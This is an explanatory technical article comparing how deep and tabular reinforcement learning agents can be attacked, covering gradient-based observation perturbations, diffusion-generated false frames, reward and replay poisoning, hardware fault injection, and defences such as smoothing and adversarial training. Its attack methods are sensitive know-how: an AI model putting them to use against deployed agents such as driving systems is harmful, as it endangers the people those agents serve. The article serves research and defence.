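# Adversarial vulnerabilities of deep reinforcement learning policies compared with tabular methods

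## Value tables, value networks and where each can be attacked

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action, the environment returns a new situation and a numerical reward, and the agent gradually adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Some agents store what they have learned in a table, with one number for each action in each situation. Others compute those numbers with a neural network, a formula that uses the same adjustable weights for every situation. An attacker can interfere with either kind, and the choice between table and network affects how the interference works and how widely the damage spreads.

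### A small grid and its table

The usual model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and the probability P(s′ | s,a) that the next state will be s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. In many tasks the agent has no direct access to the state and must act on an observation, such as a camera image.

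Frozen Lake is a standard practice problem small enough to write out in full. Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026) used it in *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* to test attacks on several kinds of agent running on a microcontroller. The agent starts in one cell of a 4-by-4 grid and moves left, down, right or up, trying to reach a goal without falling into a hole. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action from what it observes, and here it can be drawn as one arrow in each cell.

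The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, where a reward that arrives k steps later is multiplied by γᵏ and γ is the discount factor. Slooff and colleagues set γ to 0.9. If every move succeeds, a route of six moves has a return of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, because the only reward comes on the sixth move. A route of ten moves has a return of about 0.39, so an agent that maximises its return will prefer the shorter route.

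The Q-value Q(s,a) is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. For the best possible policy, the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) max Q(s′,a′)

The sum runs over possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in each. An agent with these values needs no further planning. It looks up the four values for its cell and takes the action with the largest one, which is called acting greedily.

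A tabular agent for this grid stores 16 × 4 = 64 numbers. Q-learning fills them in from experience. After each move, with reward r and next state s′, it corrects a single entry:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + αδ

The temporal-difference error, δ, measures how far the stored value falls short of the target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. The learning rate α sets how much of that gap one update closes. With α = 0.7, the value in the Frozen Lake experiments, and a table of zeros, δ is 1 the first time the agent steps into the goal, and the entry for that move rises to 0.7. The next time the agent enters the cell beside the goal from the cell behind it, the target is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the entry for that move rises to 0.44. Value spreads backwards from the goal in this way, and each update leaves the other 63 entries unchanged.

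During training, the agent occasionally takes a random action so it does not settle on the first route it finds. The table converges to the optimal Q-values if γ is below 1, every state-action pair keeps receiving updates, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

### Networks in place of tables

A value table for sixteen states is short. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes an agent meant to play seven Atari video games from the screen alone. Its input was a stack of four frames, each 84 by 84 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, one frame could take 2⁷⁰⁵⁶ forms, a number with more than 2,000 digits. The games produce only a small fraction of these, but still far too many for a table. The paper calls estimating a separate value for each sequence of screens "totally impractical" because nothing the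 agent learns about one sequence carries over to another.

Their deep Q-network takes the stacked frames as input and returns one Q-value per action, between 4 and 18 of them depending on the game. Write θ for the network's weights. Training reduces the squared difference between Q(s,a;θ) and the same kind of target as before, and each step changes the weights by

θ ← θ + αδ ∇Q(s,a;θ)

where the gradient ∇Q lists how much the output would change per unit of change in each weight. The error δ is the one from tabular Q-learning. It now acts on weights that all states share.

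Two additions keep the Q-network's training stable. The first is a replay buffer, a memory of past transitions (state, action, reward, next state) from which the algorithm draws random batches. Consecutive screens are very similar, so learning from them in order would bias the weights towards the agent's most recent behaviour. Mnih and colleagues kept the most recent million frames and trained on batches of 32. The second is a target network, a copy of the Q-network with frozen weights. *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018), a survey of security problems in deep reinforcement learning, describes this technique. The algorithm computes targets from the copy and updates it at regular intervals, so the targets don't shift with every small change to the Q-network.

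Many deep agents learn a policy directly instead of deriving it from Q-values. One network, the actor, gives a probability for each action, and another, the critic, estimates V(s), the expected return from state s. (Sometimes the two are separate outputs of one network.) After a period of play, the algorithm moves the actor's weights θ along ∇log π(a|s;θ) × (R − V(s)), where π is the actor's probability and R is the return the agent obtained. This makes actions more likely if they turned out better than the critic estimated. Once training ends, the actor chooses actions without the critic, so a corrupted critic does harm only through the updates it has already affected. A deep Q-network, however, always chooses actions using its value estimates, so corrupting them at any time can change what the agent does.

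### The table as a special case

Linear function approximation lies between tables and networks and makes the relation between them exact. A designer describes each state by a list of numbers, its features x(s), and gives each action a list of weights w of the same length. The Q-value is the inner product of the two lists, which is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. The update is w ← w + αδ x(s).

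With one-hot features, state number 5 has a 1 in the fifth position and 0 everywhere else. Slooff and colleagues built this version for Frozen Lake, with 16 features and four actions, which gives 64 weights, one for each table entry. The inner product picks out one weight, and the update changes only that weight, by αδ. Each step is the same as in tabular Q-learning, so a table is a linear approximator whose states share no features.

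Features can also overlap a little or a lot. State aggregation, a simple scheme, can divide 1,000 states into ten groups of 100 and store one value per group. The result looks like a ten-row table, but updating one state's value changes the values of the other 99 in its group by the same amount. A table for a continuous quantity, such as the angle of a pole balanced on a cart, requires a similar step, dividing the range into bins. "Tabular" agents can therefore differ a good deal in how finely they distinguish between situations.

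### Input gradients

For almost any input to a Q-network, one can calculate how steeply a Q-value rises or falls as a given pixel brightens. Together these slopes form the input gradient, which is different from the gradient with respect to the weights that training uses. If an attacker may alter each input value by at most ε, the attack budget, then to a first approximation the largest possible change in the output is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. With the Atari network's 28,224 input values, a slope of 0.01 at each and an ε of 0.01, the effects of these tiny alterations add up to about 2.8. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, regard gradient attacks as the greatest threat to a neural network whose internals the attacker can observe.

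A value table has no useful gradient with respect to its input. In a grid, the cell numbers are only labels, so there is no gradient between cell 5 and cell 6. If the rows stand for bins of a continuous reading, the output is constant within each bin and jumps at the edges, so the gradient is zero or undefined. An attacker therefore has to search, checking which action would be triggered by each state that could plausibly be reported. This takes only a handful of lookups on a small grid, so the lack of a gradient matters most when there are too many possible observations to try.

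The property depends on the form of the input as much as on the network. The deep agent in the Frozen Lake experiments received its cell as a one-hot vector. It has an input gradient in principle, but an attacker who can only replace one cell number with another cannot change the input by three hundredths of a cell, and so is in the same position as someone attacking the table.

### Updates that reach other states

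Shared weights have a second effect, on learning. Suppose the agent makes an update at s, and let s′ stand for any other state, whether or not it comes next. The weights change by αδ x(s), so the value of the same action at s′ changes by

αδ × (inner product of x(s) and x(s′))

Take α = 0.1 and δ = 10.

| Features | x(s) | x(s′) | Change at s | Change at s′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.4) | 1.25 | 1.2 |
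| One-hot | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The agent has never visited s′ in this example, but because the two states share features, the value of s′ moves almost as far as the value of the state the agent did visit. If the error of 10 came from a reward that someone tampered with, the tampering has changed both values.

For a network, the same formula holds approximately for small steps, with the features replaced by the gradients ∇Q with respect to the weights at the two state-action pairs. Researchers call the inner product of these gradients the neural tangent kernel. According to *Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a single error at one pair can substantially shift the value of another when the kernel between them is large. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (2019) arranges the kernel as a matrix with a row and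 a column for every state-action pair. The off-diagonal entries determine how much an update at one pair changes the value of another, and for a table they are all zero.

One-hot inputs do not by themselves remove the coupling between states. In a network with a hidden layer, all states share the weights from that layer to the outputs, so two cells with entirely separate inputs can still be coupled. The coupling also changes during training, because the gradients depend on the weights. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) points out that the usual theory rests on assumptions at odds with ordinary training, which uses batches of data rather than the full set. The kernel is therefore a good guide to a single update but a less reliable one over a whole training run.

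Removing the coupling would stop a false update from spreading, but the agent also relies on that coupling to handle screens it has never seen. *Evolution of Q Values for Deep Q Learning in Stable Baselines* (2020) calls a kernel with small off-diagonal entries "a double-edged sword": the values converge better, but the network loses much of its ability to learn quickly in a large state space.

Coupling between states' values can also make an error grow. Suppose two states share a single weight w, so that their values are w and 2w, and the first leads to the second with no reward. If w starts at 10 and γ is close to 1, the first state appears undervalued by about 10, and an update with α = 0.1 raises w to about 11. This raises the second state's value to about 22, so the first now appears undervalued by about 11. If the algorithm keeps updating on this transition alone, w grows without limit,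 although the true value of both states may be zero. In a table, the same updates would change only the first state's value, which would settle close to the second's.

Each update to a value table changes only one entry, but training can spread an error to other entries through the update target. Suppose an attacker adds 10 to an entry that is already the largest in its row. At γ = 0.9, the target for any move leading into that state rises by 9, and with α = 0.7, the next update of such a move will be 6.3 higher than it should be. Later updates can then carry the error back another step.

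### Points of attack

Behzadan and Munir's survey divides the attack surface into the environment, sensors, reward signal, experience memory and actuator, while *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020) sorts attacks by whether they target the state, action, model or reward. An attacker who overrides a trained agent's actuator can ignore its policy, so it hardly matters there whether the agent uses a table or a network. The difference matters at four other points: observations, opponents, rewards and updates, and stored values together with the activations a network computes from them.

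An attack at any of these points depends on what the attacker knows and how much the attacker may change. Behzadan and Munir separate knowledge of the agent (its algorithm, parameters and reward function) from knowledge of the environment's dynamics, and an attacker may know a lot about one and little about the other. White-box attacks use the agent's weights and internal computations, while black-box attacks do not. A budget limits the changes an attacker can make. For images, it might cap the number of pixels changed per frame or allow changes to only one in every N frames.

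An observation attack changes what the agent observes but not the environment. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) studies a version in which the attacker sees the true state s and shows the agent another state from a permitted neighbourhood of s. The environment still transitions from s and gives the true reward, so any loss comes from the agent choosing a bad action. The strongest attackers in the paper's experiments also know the agent's Q-values. For a fixed agent, the attacker's task is a Markov decision process in which the actions are false observations and the reward is the negative of the agent's reward. An attacker can therefore use reinforcement learning to learn which false observations to show. This argument doesn't depend on whether the agent stores its values in a table or a network.

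An opponent in a game can attack an agent without access to its sensors, because the opponent is part of the agent's environment. An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to make one particular agent fail using only legal moves, while the agent observes everything correctly. The attacker may know nothing of the victim's weights, but it must play against the victim, or a copy of it, many times. Similar attacks can work outside games. Behzadan and Munir report an earlier experiment of theirs in which rearranging obstacles on a road steered a self-driving agent off its intended path.

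An attacker can target rewards and updates while the agent learns. Reward poisoning adds some amount to r, and therefore to δ. The attacker can do this indirectly too: if a vehicle's reward depends on its distance from a destination, as measured by satellite positioning, a false position signal corrupts both the observation and the reward. In deep agents, the replay buffer is another target. Plain tabular Q-learning uses each transition once and discards it. If the algorithm of Mnih and colleagues draws a batch of 32 from a full buffer after every step, it will use each stored transition, including any forged one, about 32 times on average before overwriting it.

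The last point of attack is inside the device, where the attacker alters table entries, network weights or activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes between input and output). Slooff and colleagues assume an attacker with physical access who disturbs the power supply or the clock at a chosen moment. This attacker knows the program but not the learned values, which is less than "white-box" usually implies. A table lookup has no hidden layer to disturb, but a fault in the code that compares the entries and picks the largest can still change the action while every stored number stays correct.

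### Are tables safer?

The apparent safety advantage of tables over networks is hard to test, because tables are practical only for small state spaces and comparisons are seldom like for like. With ten bins per sensor, a table needs 10,000 rows for four sensors and 10²⁰ for twenty. Most attacks on networks involve images or continuous readings, while most attacks on tables involve small grids, so the effect of problem size is hard to separate from the effect of how the agent stores its values. Even studies that include both kinds of agent do not fully separate these effects. Slooff and colleagues ran tabular, linear and deep agents on the same hardware, but searched for faults using different ranges and success criteria, and they warn against treating the fault counts as comparable measures of vulnerability. Venkatesh and colleagues moved from a tabular grid to a continuous version of the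 same grid, but also changed the discount factor and the training method.

The idea also combines three claims, each of which can be true without the others. One is that a table is harder to fool. The lack of an input gradient supports this claim, but an observation attack succeeds whenever the right action for the reported state is wrong for the true one. Venkatesh and colleagues note that an attacker can exploit a greedy policy even when its Q-values are accurate. Better learning would not help such an agent, since its table is already correct.

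Another claim is that damage to a table stays local. This is true of a single update, which changes only one entry. Over a training run, how far the damage spreads depends on how many other states take their targets from the damaged entry, and on whether later experience overwrites the error first.

The third is that a table can be read in full, and one with sixty-four numbers fits on an index card. Slooff and colleagues describe the table as an exact representation of the state-action values that is useful for understanding how learning proceeds, which isn't true of a network's weights. But a false entry of 0.6 looks much like a true one. To tell them apart, an auditor has to compare each entry with the value it should have given the reward and the next value, which requires a trustworthy record of what the environment does.

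## Small changes to what a neural network observes

A network can clearly favour one action and still switch to another when every pixel changes by less than the eye can detect. The tiny effects of these changes add up across thousands of inputs, so this can happen even without a mistake in training.

### The fast gradient sign method

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, and the gap between their Q-values is a linear function of the observation, g(x) = w·x + c. The agent takes the first action while g is positive. An attacker adds a perturbation η to the observation, changing each input by at most ε, and the gap changes by w·η, the sum of each weight times the change in its input. Each term is most negative when the change has the full size ε and the opposite sign to its weight. The attacker's best choice is therefore

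η = −ε sign(w)

which shrinks the gap by ε Σ|wᵢ|. If that is more than the gap itself, the agent takes the other action.

For example, if the Atari network's 28,224 inputs have a mean absolute weight of 0.001 and ε is 0.005, the shift is 28,224 × 0.001 × 0.005, or about 0.14, which would be enough to erase a gap of 0.1. With four inputs and the same mean weight and ε, the shift is 0.00002, which would barely change that gap.

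Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equally large and each input moves up or down by ε at random, the typical shift for 28,224 inputs is 0.00084, which is 168 times smaller than the attacker's. This factor is the square root of the number of inputs, so with four inputs the attacker's shift is only twice the typical random shift.

However, the illustration makes small observations look safer than they are, because it keeps the weights the same. A network with four inputs needs larger weights to distinguish situations, and with a mean weight of about 7, the shift would again be 0.14. Having few inputs removes most of the attacker's advantage over random noise, but it doesn't guarantee a small shift.

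Neural networks are not linear, but they often behave almost linearly over a surprisingly large region around an input. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues devised for image classifiers in 2014, uses the network's gradient at the current input in place of w. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, adapted it to agents. An attack on a classifier normally starts from the correct label, and a game frame has none, so they assumed that the agent's preferred action a* was the right one. They defined the loss J(x) = −log π(a*|x), which rises as the probability of a* falls, and added

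η = ε sign(∇J(x))

where the gradient is taken with respect to the pixels. With two actions, this is the same perturbation as in the linear case.

A deep Q-network is harder to attack using gradients because it acts greedily, so its choice of action is constant almost everywhere and has a gradient of zero. Huang and colleagues solved this by converting the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates them and scales them to sum to 1. They used these probabilities only to compute the attack, and the agent still acted greedily. This method doesn't work on a value table, because its stored values have no useful gradient with respect to the input either.

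### Early results on Atari games

Huang and colleagues trained agents to play Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, using deep Q-learning and two algorithms that learn a policy directly, TRPO and A3C. In many cases, an ε of 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 cut the score by half or more. All three kinds of agent were vulnerable, the Q-learning agents most of all.

An ordinary image file stores brightness in steps of about 0.004, so a change of 0.001 is lost when the frame is saved as one. The policies were clearly fragile, but an attacker could exploit them with a change this small only by altering the pixel values between the game or camera and the network.

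Huang and colleagues also let the attacker spread the same total change unevenly. For ε = 0.001, the total is about 28, enough to turn 28 input values from black to white. Concentrating the change on the most influential pixels did the most damage for a given ε. In Pong, this attack added a false ball below the real one.

An attacker who doesn't have the agent's weights can train a substitute on the same game, compute perturbations for the substitute and add them to the agent's observations. These attacks were less effective than white-box attacks, and less effective still when the substitute had learned with a different algorithm, but they lowered the score significantly in most games. Keeping the weights secret is therefore weak protection if the attacker can train in a copy of the environment.

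*Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) compares FGSM with random noise on an A3C agent that played Pong from 42-by-42-pixel frames. Noise of up to 0.02 per pixel made little difference and noise of 0.05 severely degraded play, whereas FGSM succeeded with an ε of 0.001. Random changes to the 1,764 inputs tend to cancel out, which would lead one to expect a difference of roughly this size.

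### Attacking a sequence of decisions

An attack on an image classifier succeeds when the label is wrong, but an agent's mistakes matter only if they reduce its return, and many do not. In Pong, for example, the six actions have only three distinct effects (up, down and stay), so an attack can change the chosen action without changing how the paddle moves.

An attacker can perturb fewer frames by choosing when to attack. Kos and Song perturbed a frame only when the agent's own value estimate was above a threshold, because they reasoned that a high value means a reward is close. This method perturbed about 120 frames per episode and was very effective, while perturbing every tenth frame altered about 125 and did much less harm. They also found that recomputing the perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it in between worked as well as computing a new one for each frame. A common alternative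 is to attack when the gap between the best and worst actions' Q-values is largest. An attacker can read that gap from a row of a table as easily as from a network's outputs.

The attacker can also choose which mistake to cause. FGSM pushes the agent away from its preferred action and leaves the replacement to chance. A more harmful attack looks for the false observation s̃ that minimises

Q(s, π(s̃))

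where s is the true state. The agent picks its action from the false observation, but the attacker judges that action by its value in the real situation.

This attack still plans only one step ahead. Q accounts for the future, but only as if the attack stopped after this step. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning can plan a whole series of false observations. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) explain in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* that an attacker that outputs the false observation itself learns slowly when the observation is large. A more efficient version, PA-AD, learns only which bad action to aim for at each step and uses a gradient attack to find the observation that produces it.

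Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, ran several kinds of attack on simulated walking robots. The agents had learned with PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, without any special protection. The table gives average returns, with an ε of 0.075 for the one-legged Hopper and 0.05 for the two-legged Walker2d.

| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d |
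|---|---|---|
| None | 3,081 | 4,662 |
| Random noise | 2,923 | 4,628 |
| Gradient attack guided by the critic | 2,035 | 4,584 |
| Gradient attack on the action probabilities | 1,763 | 4,507 |
| Learned false observations | 79 | 719 |
| Learned target actions (PA-AD) | 823 | 336 |

The learned attackers reduced the Walker2d policy's return by 85% and 93%, even though it appeared robust when tested with noise and the two gradient attacks. Hopper's observation consists of only 11 numbers, so these failures do not require an input of thousands of pixels.

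### A formal model of false observations

Huan Zhang and colleagues gave observation attacks a formal model in 2020, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds one item to the usual definition: for each state s, a set B(s) of states that the attacker may show in its place. The attacker is a function ν that picks ν(s) from this set, and the agent draws its action from π(·|ν(s)). Against a fixed policy, the strongest attacker reduces the value of each state to

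V(s) = min Σ π(a|ŝ) [R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)]

where the minimum is over the states ŝ in B(s), the outer sum over actions and the inner sum over next states.

An ordinary Markov decision process always has a policy that is best from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues showed that such a policy may not exist under attack. Suppose an attacker can make two rooms look like each other. Going left earns 1 in the first room, going right earns 1 in the second, and the episode then ends. An agent that always goes left earns 1 in the first room and 0 in the second, and an agent that always goes right gets the reverse. No policy is best in both rooms, whether it is stored in a two-row table or a neural network.

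Li and colleagues avoid the conflict between robustness and optimal play, in principle, by restricting the attacker. In their version, the attacker can only show the agent states in B(s), all of which call for the same best action as the true state s. An agent following the ordinary optimal policy therefore always acts correctly. This assumption is reasonable for faint noise on an image, but by definition it excludes an attacker who can change which action looks best, for example by making a pedestrian disappear.

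### Images with a different meaning

When an agent acts on images, an attack that changes each pixel by at most ε usually leaves the objects where they were. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that the best defences of recent years owe much of their success to this limit. Their attack, SHIFT, removes the limit and aims to produce a realistic image of a situation different from the true one.

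SHIFT uses a diffusion model, a network that produces an image by removing noise from it step by step. The attacker first trains it on normal play to generate a plausible next frame from the preceding frames and actions. During the attack, each denoising step also changes the image to lower Q(s, π(s̃)), the value in the true state s of the action the agent chooses when shown the altered frame s̃. The attack also corrects the image using an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal frames, whose error grows when an image looks unnatural. One diffusion model works for all agents in an environment, but the attacker needs the victim's policy and value function, and Sun and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows about any defence.

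The attack has two versions. SHIFT-O generates each frame from the true history, and in a driving simulator it removed the pedestrians and bicycles from a crossing ahead of the car. SHIFT-I generates each frame from the false frames it has already shown, and it made the car appear to have already passed the crossing. SHIFT-I's frames are consistent with one another, but a single observation of the true state would reveal the attack.

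Under both versions of the attack, SHIFT-O and SHIFT-I, an unprotected deep Q-network's score in Pong fell from 21 to −21, the worst possible. In the driving simulator, its return fell from 40.3 to 9.8 under SHIFT-O and 6.2 under SHIFT-I. Five defended agents also did badly in Pong, though those that used diffusion models to clean the image did better when SHIFT-O attacked only a quarter of the frames. In Freeway, where the unattacked network scored 34.1, two agents trained for smoothness never fell below 19, so the loss of reward was not always more than 50%, the figure Sun and colleagues give.

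In Freeway, the share of actions an attack changes is also a poor predictor of how much it lowers the score. When an agent with a diffusion-based defence saw images rotated by one degree, 26.9% of its actions changed and it scored 27.2. Under SHIFT-O, fewer actions changed (22.8%), but the score was lower, at 21.8. An ordinary gradient attack with a large ε of 15/255 changed only 3.2% of actions, and the agent scored 29.0.

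Ezgi Korkmaz, who proposed the rotation attack, has studied the directions in which small changes to an image most affect an agent's decisions. In 2022, Korkmaz found that these directions are largely shared between states and even between different Atari games, and that they remain after adversarial training. If so, they reflect something common to the environments or to how networks learn from them, and an attacker may be able to reuse a direction found in one game against an agent that plays another.

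SHIFT uses the network's gradients to find its images, but their effect doesn't depend on a flaw in the network. If an image shows an empty crossing, driving on is the correct response to that image. A vision system that identified every object correctly and passed the result to a value table would make the same mistake.

### Perturbations that build on earlier ones

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack meant to coordinate small perturbations over time. The attacker is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Its input includes recent observations, the agent's actions and its own earlier perturbations, in windows of 5, 10 and 20 steps. It learns from recorded attacks, guided by an estimate A of how much more effective each perturbation was than usual in that situation. The method replaces A with A/(1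 + λ|A|), which can't exceed 1/λ in size, to stop a few overestimates from dominating.

In Breakout, the attack by He and colleagues reduced a deep Q-network's score from 356 to 6.6, compared with 34 under FGSM. An earlier learned attack did equally well, reducing the score to 6.4, but was much weaker against agents trained with PPO. When both the new attack and FGSM were computed on a substitute network, without access to the target's weights, the gap between them was larger, with scores of 28 and 118. The new attack's reported average margin over earlier learned attacks, though, was only about 3%.

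The method depends heavily on its training data. In Seaquest, an attacker trained on recordings of successful FGSM attacks cut a deep Q-network's score from 2,385 to 360. An attacker trained on recordings of mostly ineffective random attacks cut it only to 2,326.

### Training a smoother policy

The most direct defence is to penalise a policy for reacting to small changes. During training, smoothness regularisation adds a multiple of

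max D(π(·|s), π(·|s̃))

to the loss, where D measures the difference between two sets of action probabilities and the maximum is over all s̃ in B(s). Finding the exact maximum is hard for a network, so in practice the algorithm searches for a bad s̃ by gradient steps or computes an upper bound.

Li and colleagues compared this defence with others on four robots, each under six attacks. Each cell gives the return without an attack, then under the worst of the six.

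| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| Smoothness | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| Adversarial | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| Adversarial, milder attacker | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

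The smoothness penalty reduced returns little or not at all in normal play and greatly improved them under the worst attack, but that attack still removed more than half of the return on every robot. One reason, according to Andam and colleagues, is that the penalty treats each state separately and doesn't account for errors that build up along a trajectory. An attacker can exploit this by coordinating its perturbations. In He and colleagues' tests on Pong, a deep Q-network with this protection scored 18.9 without an attack and 17.4 under FGSM, but −8.2 under the transformer's attack.

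The penalty also covers only changes in B(s). Enlarging B(s) to include SHIFT's images would force the agent to act the same way at an empty crossing as at one full of pedestrians, which would make it useless as a driver.

### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training exposes the agent to attacks while it learns, so that it maximises its return against the strongest permitted attacker. Kos and Song retrained their Pong agent on perturbed frames, and it then resisted FGSM, even at values of ε not used in retraining. But when they mapped the agent's choices in the space around a single frame, the regions for different actions were still fragmented, seemingly more than before. The agent had learned to resist perturbations found by one method, but an attacker could still use others. He and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pong, where an adversarially trained deep Q-network scored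 17.9 without an attack, 16.1 under FGSM and −10.2 under their own attack.

In the comparison above, plain adversarial training also lowered the return without an attack by 32% to 72%. The best policy under Li and colleagues' restricted attacker is also the best policy without one, so the loss can't come from a conflict between robustness and return without an attack. They attribute it to the way training searches for a policy. Policy-gradient methods change the policy step by step to raise the return, but the strongest attacker sharply lowers the return wherever a policy is fragile. Training then stops at a robust policy with a low return, from which no path of steadily rising return leads to a better one.

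The problem also occurs with tabular policies. Li and colleagues reproduced it in a task with two states and two actions, where the policy was a table of action probabilities. About a third of the starting policies got stuck at a poor solution.

Their remedy is to train against an attacker that tries to change the action probabilities as much as possible instead of minimising the return. Combined with some ordinary training, this kept performance close to normal without an attack and gave the best worst-case performance of the four methods on every robot (last row of the table). Much of the performance loss from adversarial training therefore seems avoidable. Losses under attack are still large, from 34% on HalfCheetah to 64% on Hopper.

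Training a second agent as the attacker also roughly doubles the computation. Andam and colleagues avoid this by reusing the trajectories from ordinary training. For each recorded action, they calculate how probable it would have been under the worst permitted observation and divide that by its actual probability. The product of these ratios along a trajectory is that trajectory's weight, and the weighted average of the returns estimates how well the agent would do under attack. Over many steps, the product tends to shrink toward zero or grow very large, so they use short stretches of each trajectory and raise ε gradually.

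### Attacks that leave something to learn

Adversarial training can also fail because the attack makes the task impossible. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent crossing a narrow bridge. The agent can recover from heavy interference on open ground, but the same interference on the bridge makes it fall every time. If there is no other route, it never learns what is on the far side.

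They propose to vary the attack's strength so that a fixed share α of the reward always remains within reach. Write Q₀ for the best achievable value of an action without an attack and Q₁ for the best achievable value under the worst attack. An attack is α-reward-preserving if an agent that adapts to it can still obtain at least

Q₁ + α(Q₀ − Q₁)

With Q₀ = 10, Q₁ = −2 and α = 0.6, for example, the agent must still be able to reach 5.2.

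In a small problem with known rules, standard algorithms can compute both values for every table entry, which fixes the threshold. Finding all the attacks that respect the threshold is much harder, because each candidate requires solving a full planning problem. Schott and colleagues call this search intractable even for tables. Their tabular algorithm instead adjusts a maximum attack strength for each state and action, and it guarantees only a locally stable solution. It also addresses attacks on the environment's dynamics rather than on observations. On a small grid, an agent trained for the worst case became so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal, while one trained with α = 0.3 reached it.

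For deep agents, the thresholds have to be estimated. An additional critic takes the attack's strength as an input and predicts the return, and the algorithm uses these predictions to decide how strong an attack to apply. Schott and colleagues tested this with observation attacks on HalfCheetah. Agents trained at one fixed strength did well at that strength and poorly at others, while agents trained with the reward-preserving method at α = 0.6 did well over the whole range and kept more of their normal performance. The evidence is thin because it comes from one robot and three training runs per setting, and the test attacks were random noise and two single-step gradient methods. Li and colleagues' attacks on Walker2d show how much such tests can miss.

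### Filtering the observation

Some defences filter the observation before the agent uses it and leave the policy unchanged. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested 192 combinations of agent, attack and filter, with 600 episodes each and ε up to 0.05. The tasks were landing a spacecraft, with 8 numbers as input, and driving on a motorway, with 25. They averaged the return over the values of ε and divided it by the normal return, so a score of 1 means no loss.

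On the landing task, FGSM reduced a deep Q-network's score to 0.79. An agent trained with SAC, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions, fell to 0.59 under projected gradient descent, which replaces the single step of FGSM with ten smaller ones. Averaging the last three observations raised the SAC agent's score to 0.75. On the motorway task, this smoothing lowered scores more than any attack did, although Mohan and colleagues describe it as consistently strong. The SAC agent scored 1.00 under attack without smoothing and about 0.54 with it, perhaps because the agent needed up-to-date positions. On the landing task, a detector that replaced suspicious observations with older ones lowered the deep Q-network's score to about −2.

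The PPO driver scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and with every filter, including those that ruined the SAC driver's performance. Most likely, the PPO driver's behaviour hardly depended on what it observed. An agent that ignores its observations is unaffected by false ones, so a high score under attack is not enough to show that a policy is good.

### How hard the attacker tries

These robustness scores are upper bounds, since a better attacker might push the return lower. Andam and colleagues found that the success of learned attackers depends heavily on settings such as the learning rate, and that the settings that produced the strongest attacker against one agent were often ineffective against another. If researchers tune their attackers on one defence and reuse the settings on the next, the second can look more robust only because the attackers were poorly tuned for it. Andam and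 colleagues trained 2,328 attackers against each agent, where earlier studies typically used between 30 and 200. Only a certificate, which bounds the effect of every permitted perturbation, removes the dependence on the attacker's skill.

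## False observations given to a tabular agent

An attacker can't use gradients against a value table, but can still mislead the agent if a false observation makes it look up the wrong row.

### Reading the wrong row

Suppose an agent stands against the top wall of a grid with the goal directly to its right. Its table is correct and selects "right" in this cell and "up" in the cell below, where going up first or right first gives an equally short route. An attacker who can shift the reported position by one cell reports the cell below. The agent moves up, hits the wall and stays where it is, and this continues for as long as the attacker repeats the report.

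Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, built an example in which the agent had an optimal policy stored without function approximation. It easily reached a target with a reward of 1 while avoiding traps with a reward of −1. An attacker who could report any of the four neighbouring cells as the agent's location repeatedly steered it into a trap. The paper reports a return of minus infinity, which must be the undiscounted sum, because with the paper's discount factor of 0.9 the return could not fall below −10.

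The paper uses the example to distinguish two weaknesses. A network may extract the wrong features from its input, and a policy may choose badly when its input describes the wrong state, even if the agent reads that input correctly. A table removes only the first weakness. The two weaknesses also have different remedies. On Ant, a simulated robot with 111 inputs, an unprotected agent's return under the worst attack was −872. Smoothing the network raised it to 2,511, and training an agent with memory against a learned attacker raised it to 716. Combining the two remedies gave 3,765.

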